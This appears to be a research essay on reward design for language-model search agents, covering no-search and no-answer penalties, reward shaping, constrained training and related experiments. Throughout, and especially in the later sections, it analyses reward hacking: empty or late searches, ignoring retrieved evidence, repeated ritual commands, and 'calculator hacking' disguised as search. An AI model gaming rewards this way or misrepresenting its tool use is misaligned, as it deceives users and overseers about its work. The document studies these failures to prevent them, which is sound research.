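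The argument for the penalty has to be about learning. An agent's score after a search improves as it learns to write better queries and read the results. An agent that gets 0.55 from searching today might get 0.70 after more practice, but plain F1 may train it to stop searching before it gets there. A penalty of 0.1 keeps it practising. Once searching scores 0.70, training favours searching even without the penalty, which could then be removed. Song and colleagues' search reward, which they dropped after the first stage of training, fits this reasoning.

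### Why one search is enough

An agent avoids the whole no-search penalty with its first search, so searching again brings no extra reward by itself. A bonus for every search, by contrast, increases the reward each time. With a bonus of 0.1 per call, a correct answer after one search earns 1.1 and a wrong answer after twelve searches earns 1.2. Under F1+, the same two rollouts earn 1 and 0, respectively. An agent can still avoid the penalty with a single useless query.

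Repeatable bonuses have long caused this kind of failure. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. In his lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at its goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, each of those steps earns a net 2 points, and the bicycle can keep gaining points by riding in circles without ever reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this problem in a 1998 experiment, when their simulated bicycle rode around the starting point in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. They had rewarded it for driving towards the goal but had not punished it for driving away.

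Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that a one-time bonus avoids this accumulation but can still change which course of action the agent prefers, as the search example above shows. They add that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes and delayed endings. They found two recurrent faults in rewards that a language model had written for agents in small grid worlds, one of which was "reward flooding". One of their warning signs is an average shaped reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20%.

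A designer who wants at least k searches can keep the total bounded in two ways. One is to subtract α from any rollout with fewer than k searches. The other is to subtract α/k for each search that is missing. With α = 0.1 and k = 3, the two versions pay as follows:

| Searches made | All-or-nothing penalty | Graded penalty | Bonus of 0.1 per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.067 | 0.1 |
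| 2 | −0.1 | −0.033 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The all-or-nothing version gives no credit for a second search, so it provides no training signal until some rollout makes three. That could take a long time, since the 3-billion-parameter model of Xu and colleagues settled on one search per question with every algorithm they used. The graded version rewards going from one search to two, but each added search earns only 0.033, so an agent will skip one that lowers F1 by more than that. In both versions, the agent could give up as much as 0.1 of F1 to reach the required number of searches, now on questions where one search was enough as well as on those where none was needed.

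### Why the penalty can change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, established which additions to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. Their method, potential-based reward shaping, assigns a number Φ, called the potential, to every state the agent can be in. At each step the agent receives an extra reward equal to the change in potential:

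extra reward = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. For a search agent, the state is everything in the rollout so far.

The guarantee comes from a cancellation. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a rollout add up to

[Φ(state 1) − Φ(state 0)] + [Φ(state 2) − Φ(state 1)] + … = Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If every final state has the same potential, usually 0, the total added reward is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot favour one policy over another. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition may make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

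In Klassen's bicycle example, the potentials along the route are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward earns 3 extra points and a step back loses 3, so a full loop adds nothing. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps in a loop may still earn extra reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

The no-search penalty violates the condition that every final state have a potential of 0. Suppose a designer tries to turn the penalty into a valid potential, with Φ = −0.1 before the first search and Φ = 0 afterwards. An agent that searches receives +0.1 at that moment, but one that answers from memory receives the same +0.1 on its last step, when the potential must rise to 0. Both rollouts therefore receive the same total from shaping. To recover the penalty, the designer would have to leave the final potential at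 −0.1 for rollouts without a search and set it to 0 for the rest. The no-answer penalty likewise needs a lower final potential for rollouts that end without an answer.

This restriction has caused problems in other work. In *Reward Machines* (2020), an agent must fetch coffee without breaking any decorations. Breaking one ends the episode but earns the agent a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0, because the method cannot give a bad ending a lower potential than a good one. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies the potential of the last state as the term that can change the best policy, and leaves that risk in place to speed up learning.

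A forced-action penalty is meant to change which policy is best, so it cannot keep the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. In the example with scores of 0.60 and 0.55, the best policy is to answer from memory under F1 and to search under F1+. An addition that never changed the best policy would leave the agent answering from memory. With GRPO, it would not even speed up learning if the algorithm scored each rollout by its total, because a proper potential adds the same constant to all eight rollouts and subtracting the group mean removes it. An algorithm that credits each step separately could still benefit.

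Other designers of agent rewards have worked outside the guarantee. *TACO* (2026) checks whether a model's provisional answer is correct before and after it uses a tool, and rewards the difference. This has the form of a change in potential, but the paper uses the theorem to argue that the design is sound and claims no end-to-end guarantee, partly because GRPO normalises the result. *Tev* (2026) deliberately gives up the guarantee to reward partial progress, while ensuring that any rollout that passes the task outscores any that fails. A version of F1+ built on exact match would have the same property, since a correct answer earns at least 0.9 and a failure at most 0. Even with this ordering, a policy that fails more often can earn a higher average reward than one that incurs a deduction on each success.

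### A fixed price or an adjustable one

Instead of choosing a penalty, a designer can state how often the agent may omit the action. A constrained version of the search problem would be: maximise expected F1, subject to at most 5% of rollouts containing no search. The standard way to solve such a problem is to combine the goal and the limit into one expression, the Lagrangian:

expected F1 − λ · (share of rollouts without a search − 0.05)

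The number λ is called a multiplier. When λ is fixed, the term 0.05λ is a constant that the policy can't affect, leaving F1 minus a penalty of λ for each rollout without a search. The no-search penalty in F1+ is therefore this penalty with λ fixed at 0.1. A second multiplier would correspond to β.

Girgis and colleagues use an adjustable multiplier, λ, which they raise when violations exceed the limit and lower, but never below zero, when violations are below it. In a simple version of the rule, each update could add 0.5 × (share without a search − 0.05) to λ. If 25% of rollouts skip the search, λ rises by 0.1. If none do, it falls by 0.025. If the agent keeps searching as the penalty shrinks, λ eventually reaches zero and the penalty disappears without any decision by the designer.

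In principle, one fixed penalty could achieve the same result. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) notes that under a regularity condition (roughly, that some policy can meet the limits with room to spare), the constrained problem and its Lagrangian have the same optimal value. But the designer does not know the right multiplier in advance, and one that suits the end of training may not suit the beginning.

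When every rollout in a group fails, GRPO's normalisation also cancels the effect of lowering λ, so a drop from 0.1 to 0.01 leaves the group's advantages unchanged. Girgis and colleagues saw the consequences in a grid world where the agent was allowed to break each of two rules in 1% of cases. When they summed the rewards before normalising, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. The rates rose towards the permitted 1% when they standardised each term before summing.

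Girgis and colleagues also compared learned multipliers with fixed weights by training a 3-billion-parameter model to drive in simulation. On scenes from real traffic, the model began with an overall score of 0.651 out of 1. Four GRPO runs with fixed weights lowered the score to between 0.445 and 0.623, while two runs with learned multipliers raised it to 0.743 and, with separate standardisation, 0.774. Better fixed weights might have narrowed the gap, since they tried only two sets, and driving differs greatly from search. They also ran a test closer to language agents, on school mathematics problems, in which they rewarded brevity and treated correctness, format and whole-number answers as constraints. At 7 billion parameters, the model answered 88.7% of problems correctly with separate standardisation, compared with 73.1% when they summed the rewards before standardising.

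For a search agent, the choice between a fixed penalty and a constraint also depends on how far the designer trusts the search engine. If search results lower the agent's expected F1 by 0.15, a fixed penalty of 0.1 will not keep it searching. Under a constraint, the adjustable multiplier would keep rising until it passed 0.15, and the agent would then search on nearly every question and lose 0.15 of expected F1 each time. A fixed penalty limits the F1 an agent will give up for a search to α, and a constraint on the search rate sets no such limit.

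## Did the penalties stabilise training when they were tried?

The penalties stabilised training in the only direct test. Xu and colleagues trained search agents with F1 and with F1+ at two model sizes, and the drops in accuracy and answer rate seen in the F1 runs did not occur with F1+. The experiment is weaker evidence that F1+ produces a better agent than exact match does, and it cannot show which of F1+'s two penalties mattered.

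### The reward experiment

Xu and colleagues compared F1, exact match and F1+ as training rewards for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the rest of the set-up fixed. They used PPO, the 2018 Wikipedia retriever and the prompt without written reasoning, which they call Fast Thinking. The training questions came from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real Google queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from more than one article. The researchers tested the agents on both collections and on five others not used in training: TriviaQA, PopQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle.

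| Model | Training reward | Average EM | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 |
| 7B | EM | 0.422 | 0.496 |
| 7B | F1+ | 0.429 | 0.525 |
| 3B | F1 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| 3B | EM | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| 3B | F1+ | 0.321 | 0.400 |

The cleanest comparison is between F1 and F1+, which differ only in the penalties. Adding the penalties raised average EM by 3.8 percentage points at 7B and by 3.3 at 3B.

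F1+ also beat exact-match (EM) training on average, but it adds both partial credit and penalties. Average EM rose by 0.7 points at 7B and 2.4 at 3B, though the 7B F1+ agent had a lower EM score than the EM-trained agent on PopQA and Bamboogle. Average F1 rose more, by 2.9 points at 7B and 4.8 at 3B, but F1 is the score that F1+ trains on. EM training was already stable with this prompt and algorithm. Without a run that adds the penalties to exact match, we can't tell whether they help a reward that doesn't collapse or only repair a problem that F1 introduced.

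The table probably understates how unstable F1 training was. An agent that had stopped answering most questions could hardly score 0.391, so the 7B F1 agent that Xu and colleagues tested must have come from before a collapse or after a recovery. They trained for 600 steps and saved the model every 100, but they don't say in their appendix how they chose which saved model to test. In an unstable run, that choice could change the score by many points.

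The appendix also mentions no random seeds or repeated runs, which matters most for the 0.7-point gain over exact match at 7B. Bamboogle has only 125 questions but counts for a seventh of the average, so five more correct answers there would raise the average by almost 0.6 points. A different seed can have a larger effect. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics three times, changing only the seed, and its accuracy was 62.7%, 65.2% and 66.0%. Their task and algorithm were different, so this is only a rough guide to the noise in a search experiment, but it suggests that the gain over exact match at 7B could easily be chance. The gains over F1 are more credible because they are larger, appear at both sizes and come with a visible change in the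 training curves.

### How much of the headline gain comes from the penalties?

Xu and colleagues combined their best prompt, algorithm and reward into an agent called Search-R1++. At 7B, its average EM was 0.442, compared with 0.403 for their reproduction of Search-R1. At 3B, the scores were 0.331 and 0.289. Xu and colleagues call the gains of 3.9% and 4.2% "relative", but these are differences in percentage points. The relative gains are about 10% and 15%.

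Most of the rise at 7B came from the prompt and the algorithm, as their other runs show:

| Prompt | Algorithm | Reward | EM at 7B | EM at 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with written reasoning | PPO | EM | 0.403 | 0.289 |
| Fast Thinking | PPO | EM | 0.422 | 0.297 |
| Fast Thinking | PPO | F1+ | 0.429 | 0.321 |
| Fast Thinking | REINFORCE | EM | 0.437 | 0.328 |
| Fast Thinking | REINFORCE | F1+ | 0.442 | 0.331 |

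With REINFORCE, the better algorithm, replacing exact match (EM) with F1+ added 0.5 points at 7B and only 0.3 at 3B, where it had added 2.4 with PPO. The gain at 7B came entirely from single-hop questions, where average EM rose from 0.520 to 0.537. On the four multi-hop collections, average EM fell from about 0.375 to 0.371. Xu and colleagues report no REINFORCE run with plain F1, so it is unknown whether training with F1 would have collapsed or whether the penalties were needed at all.

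Xu and colleagues also started from a low baseline. Jin and colleagues had published averages of 0.431 at 7B and 0.303 at 3B for Search-R1 with PPO, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully match those results. They add that other independent reproductions had the same difficulty. Compared with the published averages, Search-R1++ gains 1.1 points at 7B and 2.8 at 3B. The 7B agent trained with PPO and F1+ scored 0.429, about the same as the original Search-R1, which had no penalties.

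### What the experiment did not test

Xu and colleagues tested the two penalties only together, each at a size of 0.1, and trained no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

The no-answer penalty was probably responsible for most of the stabilising effect. The symptom diagnosed in the F1 runs was a falling answer rate, which the no-search penalty does not address. The 3B agents also searched once per question under exact match without any penalty. If the F1 agents searched as reliably, the no-search penalty would almost never have applied. A run with only the no-answer penalty would settle this.

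They counted searches when they compared algorithms but don't report counts for F1+, so we don't know whether the penalties made agents search more often, or search on questions they could already answer from memory. They also didn't test whether the agents' answers depended on the retrieved text, for example by replacing the passages with irrelevant ones. The benchmarks supply a reference answer for every question, so they don't test what an agent does when it should say it doesn't know.

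### What accuracy can reveal about reward hacking

Xu and colleagues answer the concern about reward hacking by pointing out that accuracy rose. The rise does rule out the kind of failure seen in Verma's search agent, which collected rewards for its behaviour while its answers got worse.

Retrieval also contributed to the scores. A 7B model that Jin and colleagues had trained to answer without a search engine averaged 0.276, far below the 0.442 of Search-R1++. The gap between the model without search and Search-R1++ was wider on PopQA (0.202 against 0.440) than on TriviaQA (0.539 against 0.672). An agent could therefore search, ignore the results and still answer many TriviaQA questions correctly, so average accuracy cannot distinguish such tool-call hacking from real use of the search engine.

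EM and F1 are even less informative about the no-answer penalty, since neither distinguishes a wrong answer from a missing one. Suppose one agent answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 42 right, while another answers all 100 and also gets 42 right. Both have an EM score of 0.42, but the first gave 18 wrong answers and the second gave 58. A penalty that turned blanks into guesses would therefore never lower the score, and any correct guesses would raise it. To detect the change, a designer would have to report the answer rate and the accuracy among answered questions separately for F1+, as Xu and colleagues did for F1.

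The penalty may also have recovered some answers only by correcting their formatting. Ahmadi and colleagues also required their model to put answers between tags, and they scored one trained model in two ways. It got 58.5% of problems right when only properly tagged answers counted, and 67.7% when a program also looked for the answer elsewhere in the output. If the silent F1 agents had been writing answers outside their tags, a no-answer penalty could raise their scores just by teaching them to use the tags.

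### Related rewards for search agents

A format reward can act partly like a no-answer penalty. In their later study of reward design, Jin and colleagues gave a wrong answer a small reward, λ, if the rollout followed the required format, and nothing if it did not. A rollout passes their format check only if it ends with a closed answer tag, so a correctly formatted wrong answer earns λ more than no answer. They set λ to 0.2 for models with 3 and 14 billion parameters and to 0.4 for models with 7 billion, which makes the gap two or four times as large as in F1+. The check does not require a search, so the format reward does not act like a no-search penalty.

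Twelve pairs of agents were trained, with and without the format reward, and tested on the same seven collections. "Base" models have had only general pretraining, while "instruct" models have also been trained to follow instructions.

| Model | PPO: EM reward only | PPO: with format reward | GRPO: EM reward only | GRPO: with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.303 | 0.389 | 0.312 | 0.382 |
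| 3B instruct | 0.325 | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.319 |
| 7B base | 0.431 | 0.434 | 0.350 | 0.420 |
| 7B instruct | 0.385 | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.378 |
| 14B base | 0.479 | 0.459 | 0.462 | 0.491 |
| 14B instruct | 0.433 | 0.456 | 0.446 | 0.471 |

The format reward lowered the average score in four of the twelve pairs, although Jin and colleagues conclude that it consistently improves performance, especially for base models. The largest gain in the average, 8.6 points, came from the 3B base model with PPO, whose score on Bamboogle rose from 0.088 to 0.323. Jin and colleagues argue that base models are poor at following the instructions for calling the search engine, and that the format reward makes up for this. If so, there is less reason to expect a gain from a model that has already mastered the required format.

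The size of the reward, set by λ, also mattered. For the 7B base model, a small λ had no effect, while a very large one made training converge faster but lowered final performance. Xu and colleagues tested F1+ only at 0.1, so their results don't show which values would be too small or too large for it.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *PiCA*, tried the opposite of a no-search penalty in a very similar set-up, with the same training questions, retriever and test collections. They combined an F1-based reward with a deduction for each search. Training improved faster before step 40, but the agent then shortened its responses to avoid the deductions, and its performance collapsed after step 100. Adding a learned reward for searches that made a correct answer more likely kept the response length stable. This shows that penalising an action can destabilise a search agent, but not that penalising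 the agent for skipping the action would stabilise it.

Liu and colleagues describe no collapse in the run that used the F1-based reward without the deduction, whereas Xu and colleagues found training with plain F1 unstable. Liu and colleagues' reward already included a term for correct format, and their runs lasted at most 190 steps instead of 600, either of which could explain the difference.

### Required actions outside search

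Shi, Mei and colleagues (2026) used a closer parallel to the no-answer penalty in *Improving Visual Reasoning with Iterative Evidence Refinement*. They trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to answer questions about pictures. At each turn, the model could either give its answer or request another look at the relevant part of the image, which meant inserting the model's stored representation of that region into its reasoning. The model received a small "signal reward" for doing either, to discourage outputs that did neither. The reward therefore had much the same purpose as a no-answer penalty, although it was a bonus instead of a deduction.

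Shi and colleagues report that without this reward, training went well at first, but the total reward later fell almost to zero. With it, training stayed stable. The signal reward belonged to a component worth at most 0.2 out of a possible total of 1.6, so its absence alone cannot explain the fall. The model must also have lost rewards for correct answers and proper format.

A second term, the "richness reward", penalised very short reasoning. Without it, the model met the requirement to reason by producing empty reasoning tags. Its average response length dropped sharply, while its longest responses became erratic and often repetitive. A no-search penalty has a similar loophole, since the model can avoid it by issuing a useless query.

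Shi and colleagues discuss the two terms separately, but their figure caption describes one comparison, with and without "action rewards". They may therefore have removed both terms at once, in which case attributing each effect to one term is their interpretation. Their runs were also short (60 steps) and used GRPO.

Ahmadi and colleagues found evidence on both sides in their mathematics experiments. They asked a language model to write 50 reward functions and tested each by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 500 steps. Every run also included three fixed rewards for format and correctness, which already heavily penalised failing to answer. By their formulas, an output with properly tagged reasoning but no answer section earned 7 points less than a well-formed wrong answer, while a wrong answer earned only 4.5 points less than a correct one.

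Three of the 50 added rewards still led to a collapse in performance:

| Added reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None (fixed rewards only) | 43.8% |
| Up to 5 points for a correct answer, most for reasoning of 30 words or fewer | 3.0% |
| +1 if the reasoning never mentions the correct answer, −1 if it does | 5.5% |
| +3 for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters, −1 otherwise | 9.4% |

In the first of these failures, the model answered 99.3% of the 1,319 test problems but gave 1,270 wrong answers. It had learned to give an arbitrary number after almost no reasoning. Monitoring only the answer rate would have missed this. In one of the other two failures, the model learned to keep the correct number out of its reasoning, and in the other, it learned to cut its working short on harder problems.

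Ahmadi and colleagues attribute the failures to aggressive penalties that apply whether or not the answer is correct. This explanation fits the second and third failures better than the first, where the bonus was given only for correct answers. They say the first failure happened because the incentive for short reasoning dominated before the model had learned to solve the problems, but they ran no experiment to test this.

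The best single reward in the same search also judged only the form of the reasoning. It gave 3 points for at least three lines of reasoning, fewer points for one or two lines, and −1 for a missing reasoning section. Adding it raised accuracy from 43.8% with the fixed rewards alone to 64.9%. The obvious way to exploit this reward is to pad the reasoning with extra lines, so Ahmadi and colleagues examined what the model wrote. Its reasoning averaged about six lines, twice the number needed for the full 3 points. Correct responses averaged 6.5 lines and incorrect ones 5.5, and a larger share of the lines in correct responses contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). This is evidence against simple padding, though Ahmadi and colleagues note that it does not rule out subtler forms of hacking.

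## How can an agent search without using what it finds?

The no-search penalty in F1+ depends only on whether a rollout contains a search. The query can be useless and the agent can ignore the results, and the deduction still disappears. The agent in the earlier example, which expected an F1 of 0.60 from memory but 0.55 after a search, therefore has a third option:

| Behaviour | Expected F1 | Reward under F1+ |
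|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory without searching | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Search and rely on the results | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Search, ignore the results and answer from memory | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The third option earns the highest reward. If relying on the search results gave an F1 of 0.70 instead, doing so would earn the most, with or without the penalty. The agent therefore has the strongest incentive to run empty searches on questions it can answer at least as well from memory as from the results.

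### Three cheap searches

An agent can avoid the no-search penalty by sending a dummy query, such as a single letter or a phrase too vague to retrieve anything useful. It can also search after it has settled on an answer, so the results come too late to change it. It can also repeat a query, but this helps only when the designer requires several searches or rewards each one.

The evidence for these behaviours comes from agents trained with other rewards. Repetition is the best documented. The chemistry agent in *One Policy Is Enough* earned credit for its calls, and about half of them were repeats. Placeholder commands, the coding equivalent of dummy queries, appeared in an experiment described below. The late search is inferred from how the reward works and has no documented case.

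A late search would also be hard to spot. Xu and colleagues trained F1+ with a prompt that asks for no written reasoning, so a transcript shows a query, some passages and an answer. The transcript looks the same whether the answer came from the passages or from memory.

A low-effort query doesn't prove that the search was empty, either. In the Nigerian example, copying the question almost word for word was enough to find the date.

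### Tool-call hacking

*PoU* (Proof-of-Use; Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines tool-call hacking as learning "tool-calling behaviors that boost the observed reward signal without genuinely improving grounding", where grounding means basing the answer on the retrieved evidence. The paper describes two signs of it: the agent overuses a few of its tools, and its reasoning does not depend on what the tools return.

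To show the first sign, they used DeepResearcher, an agent trained to search the live web and open the pages it finds. They retrained it from scratch with a third tool, a knowledge graph (a database of how people, places and things are related), and called the result DeepResearcher+. They then counted tool calls on 1,000 questions.

| Agent | Web search | Page browser | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|
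| DeepResearcher | 88.4% | 11.6% | not available |
| DeepResearcher+ | 94.6% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| Proof-of-Use agent | 51.8% | 20.7% | 27.5% |

With more tools to choose from, the agent relied even more on web search and hardly ever opened a page. Ma and colleagues regard this as severe tool-call hacking, but the counts alone are weak evidence because web search may have been the most useful tool for these questions. DeepResearcher+ scored 37.1 and 42.4 on two sets of biomedical questions, compared with 38.9 and 42.1 for the original, so the heavier reliance on web search did not clearly make its answers worse.

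The second sign is closer to the problem with a no-search penalty. Ma and colleagues replaced the text of tool results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher kept reasoning as if it had found the information it wanted, whereas their own agent marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. They say this difference held across questions, but they show only one reasoning step from each agent and don't report how often each behavior occurred.

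Ma and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the difficulty of observing whether an agent uses evidence when training mainly rewards outcomes. Retrieval is more prone to the problem than code execution. A model that runs a program to add 500 numbers probably could not have produced the total reliably without it, and anyone can compare the program's output with the model's answer. But a model that searches for the author of a famous novel probably knows the author already, so it gives the same correct answer whether it reads the passages or ignores them.

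DeepResearcher's reward covered only format and correctness, so no forced-action penalty caused these habits. According to Ma and colleagues, once calls to one tool have led to reward early in training, the algorithm keeps reinforcing them, and the reward does not correct individual steps. A no-search penalty would also reinforce empty searches, because a rollout with one would score higher than the same rollout without it, even when the answer is wrong.

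### Rewarding sensitivity to evidence

The Proof-of-Use agent earned part of its reward by reacting when the training software tampered with its evidence. This part of the reward works as follows:

1. After each tool result, the agent must state whether the result was helpful, "yes" or "no", and list the passages it relies on.
2. The software picks one step at which the agent followed these citation rules.
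3. If the agent said "yes", the software replaces the cited passages with text on an unrelated topic. If it said "no", the software replaces one of the returned documents with an invented passage that looks relevant.
4. The software measures how the swap changes the probability that the model says "yes". The agent earns the size of the drop in the first case and the size of the rise in the second.

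Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 with the real passages. If this falls to 0.2 after the swap, the agent earns a reward of 0.7. An agent that says "yes" regardless of what it retrieves earns no reward, because its probability stays at 0.9.

The reward also has a citation term and an answer term. The citation term is +1 for each step with valid citations and −1 for each step without, averaged over the rollout. The answer term is the average of the F1 score and a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 from GPT-4o-mini, which judges whether the answer can reasonably be derived from the cited evidence. The reward is the mean of the three terms, or −1 if the format is invalid.

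The next table applies this formula to four illustrative rollouts, with an assumed swap term of 0.7 for an agent that reads its evidence and 0 for one that does not.

| Rollout | Citations | Swap | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer drawn from the evidence | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answer that follows from the evidence | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Correct answer from memory, citing passages that do not support it | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
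| Correct answer from memory without a search | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

This reward discourages answering from memory far more than F1+ does. A correct answer without a search earns 0.17, much less than a wrong answer with good citations. An agent that searches and cites passages it ignored still earns 0.33 more than one that does not search. But using the evidence earns another 0.40, whereas under F1+ it earns nothing extra unless it improves the answer.

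The swap also fails to test whether the final answer depends on the content of the passages. It tests only whether the agent's verdict on them does. An agent could learn to recognise relevant passages and still answer from memory. GPT-4o-mini would miss this if the passages happened to support the remembered answer, because it checks only whether the answer and the evidence agree.

### What Proof-of-Use achieved

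Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first on example rollouts written by GPT-5 and then with GRPO. They tested it on 3,197 questions from the same seven collections that Xu and colleagues used. Its average F1 was 56.9, compared with 53.9 for DeepResearcher. A language model judged 67.0% of its answers correct, compared with 61.8% of DeepResearcher's.

The improvement was uneven. F1 rose by 8.1 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, one of the two collections used in training, and by 7.2 on PopQA, but DeepResearcher still scored slightly higher on TriviaQA and Bamboogle. On HotpotQA, the other training collection, a version of Search-R1 scored 55.9 and the new agent scored 53.0. The new agent did better on the two biomedical sets, scoring 45.6 and 48.7 with a specialised search tool it had not been trained with.

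These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the evidence-swapping reward, because the Proof-of-Use agent also had GPT-5's examples to imitate and more sources to search. Ma and colleagues also trained the model on the retrieved passages it cited, which Search-R1 leaves out of the training loss.

Their ablations, which change one part of the reward at a time, come closer. Using two swaps per rollout instead of one made training steadier and raised its final level. Removing GPT-4o-mini's check of the answer against the evidence made training collapse suddenly late in the run. Ma and colleagues present these results as learning curves without final scores, so the size of each effect is uncertain. The collapse shows that a reward for evidence use can affect stability as well as honesty about sources, but it came from removing the answer check, not from changing the swap.

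### A bonus for any tool call

The closest test of how a no-search penalty affects tool use comes from an experiment with a reward for calling any tool. In *ProMMSearchAgent*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about pictures using image search and text search. They compared several rewards on five benchmarks.

Their preferred reward gave credit for choosing correctly whether to search. Before training, they let the model attempt each question eight times without tools. They labelled a question as requiring a tool if all eight attempts failed, and as tool-free otherwise. During training, the agent earned 0.7 for a correct answer, 0.2 for a choice that matched the label and 0.1 for correct format.

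For comparison, they replaced the 0.2 for the right choice with 0.2 for any tool call, needed or not. If the agent could collect this only once per attempt, like the term it replaced, the new term is equivalent to a no-search penalty of 0.2. Relative to the reward for a correct answer, that is almost three times the penalty in F1+. A third reward had no term for tool use, and a fourth discouraged tool use by cutting the credit for a correct answer by 10% if the agent had called a tool.

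These are the unweighted averages over the five benchmarks:

| Reward | Questions with a tool call | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 81.7% | 26.0% |
| Correctness and format only | 99.8% | 52.6% |
| Bonus for any tool call | 99.6% | 48.8% |
| 10% cost for using a tool | 81.9% | 47.7% |
| Bonus for the right choice | 88.8% | 52.8% |

Tool use was near 100% under the indiscriminate bonus, which Yan and colleagues call a classic case of reward hacking. But the agent trained without any bonus searched just as often, so the bonus alone cannot explain the behavior. An outcome reward is enough to make an agent search almost every time if searching isn't penalized and sometimes helps.

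The bonus may have done more harm to accuracy, which was lower on all five benchmarks than when only correctness and format were rewarded. The gap was 1.1 to 2.8 points on four benchmarks and 11.7 points on the fifth, which has only 171 questions. It is unclear how the bonus would cause this. The bonus cancels out once every attempt at a question includes a tool call, so any harm would have to come from questions on which some attempts still skipped the tools.

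Chance or small differences in training could also explain much of the 3.8-point gap between the indiscriminate bonus and no bonus. When Yan and colleagues kept their preferred reward but changed its weights from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, average accuracy fell by 3.3 points.

The penalty for using tools had the opposite effect. If the model answers a question correctly from memory half the time, and using a tool cuts the reward by 10%, searching raises the expected reward only if it lifts accuracy above about 56%. On SimpleVQA, one of the easier benchmarks, the agent called tools on 63.4% of questions, compared with 74.7% under the preferred reward. On the harder LiveVQA, it called them on 88.4%, compared with 94.0%. Its accuracy was 3.4 to 7.0 points lower than under the preferred reward across the five benchmarks, and Yan and colleagues conclude that the penalty made it search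 too little.

The share of questions with a tool call doesn't show whether the agent used the results. Yan and colleagues tested this for their preferred agent on 246 questions where it had run a text search. They kept its queries fixed and changed only the source of the results. The agent got 64.1% right with results from Google and 56.1% with results from a local copy of Wikipedia, so at least some of its answers depended on what it retrieved. They do not report this test for the agent with the indiscriminate bonus.

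Poor queries also disappeared during training. Early versions of the agent sent queries such as "Who is the person in the image?" to a text search engine that had no access to the image. Later versions named the person or object. This agent earned tool-use credit for vague and precise queries alike, so the improvement probably came from the reward for correct answers.

### Ritual commands

Useless actions did spread in a coding experiment that rewarded the agent for appearing to follow a procedure. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3.5-9B to fix software faults. The agent first wrote a plan with several stages. It earned 1 for a working fix and −1 for a failure. In some groups of attempts, it also gained or lost a smaller amount for each stage, depending on whether it had met that stage's requirements. A language model judged some of those requirements.

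A stage might require repeated attempts to fix and retest a program. Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an agent that satisfies the judge by running the same test command several times without changing anything. To prevent this, they added a rule-based check that penalises commands with no purpose, such as consecutive repeats.

When a 30-step training run was repeated without this check, the agent began printing text to the screen and repeating commands that only read files or did nothing. Repeated commands rose by 66.8% compared with the model before training, while the run with the check produced almost none. The agent trained without the check also made 18.7% more tool calls than the one trained with it. It solved 49.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults, compared with 56.0% with the check. The model solved 44.0% before training, so the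 agent had learned useful skills as well as pointless commands.

The stage reward applied to groups where no attempt succeeded and to groups where at least three quarters did. In an all-failure group, every attempt earns −1 for the outcome, so any differences in score come from the stage reward and the rule-based check. Without the check, an attempt can outscore another only by looking diligent.

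F1+ has the same weakness on questions the agent never gets right. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rollouts' rewards differ only by their penalties, and a dummy query gets the same advantage as a careful one.

A rule-based check catches only the patterns its designer listed. It can flag a repeated command or an empty query, but it misses a sensible query that the agent sends after settling on an answer.

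### Calculator hacking

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a related behaviour called "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. In its analysis of several GPT-5 models, OpenAI found that this was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1, which was released in 2025.

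The search in such a response has some use, since the tool does a calculation that the model may need. But the model presents it deceptively, because a user would believe that the model had looked something up when it had only done arithmetic.

OpenAI classifies the behaviour as reward hacking, but this post does not describe the reward that caused it. The behaviour is consistent with a reward for any use of the web tool. A model that needed only a sum could earn that reward by doing the sum in the browser. If that was the cause, the case would resemble a no-search penalty, which also makes reward depend on a tool call without checking its purpose.

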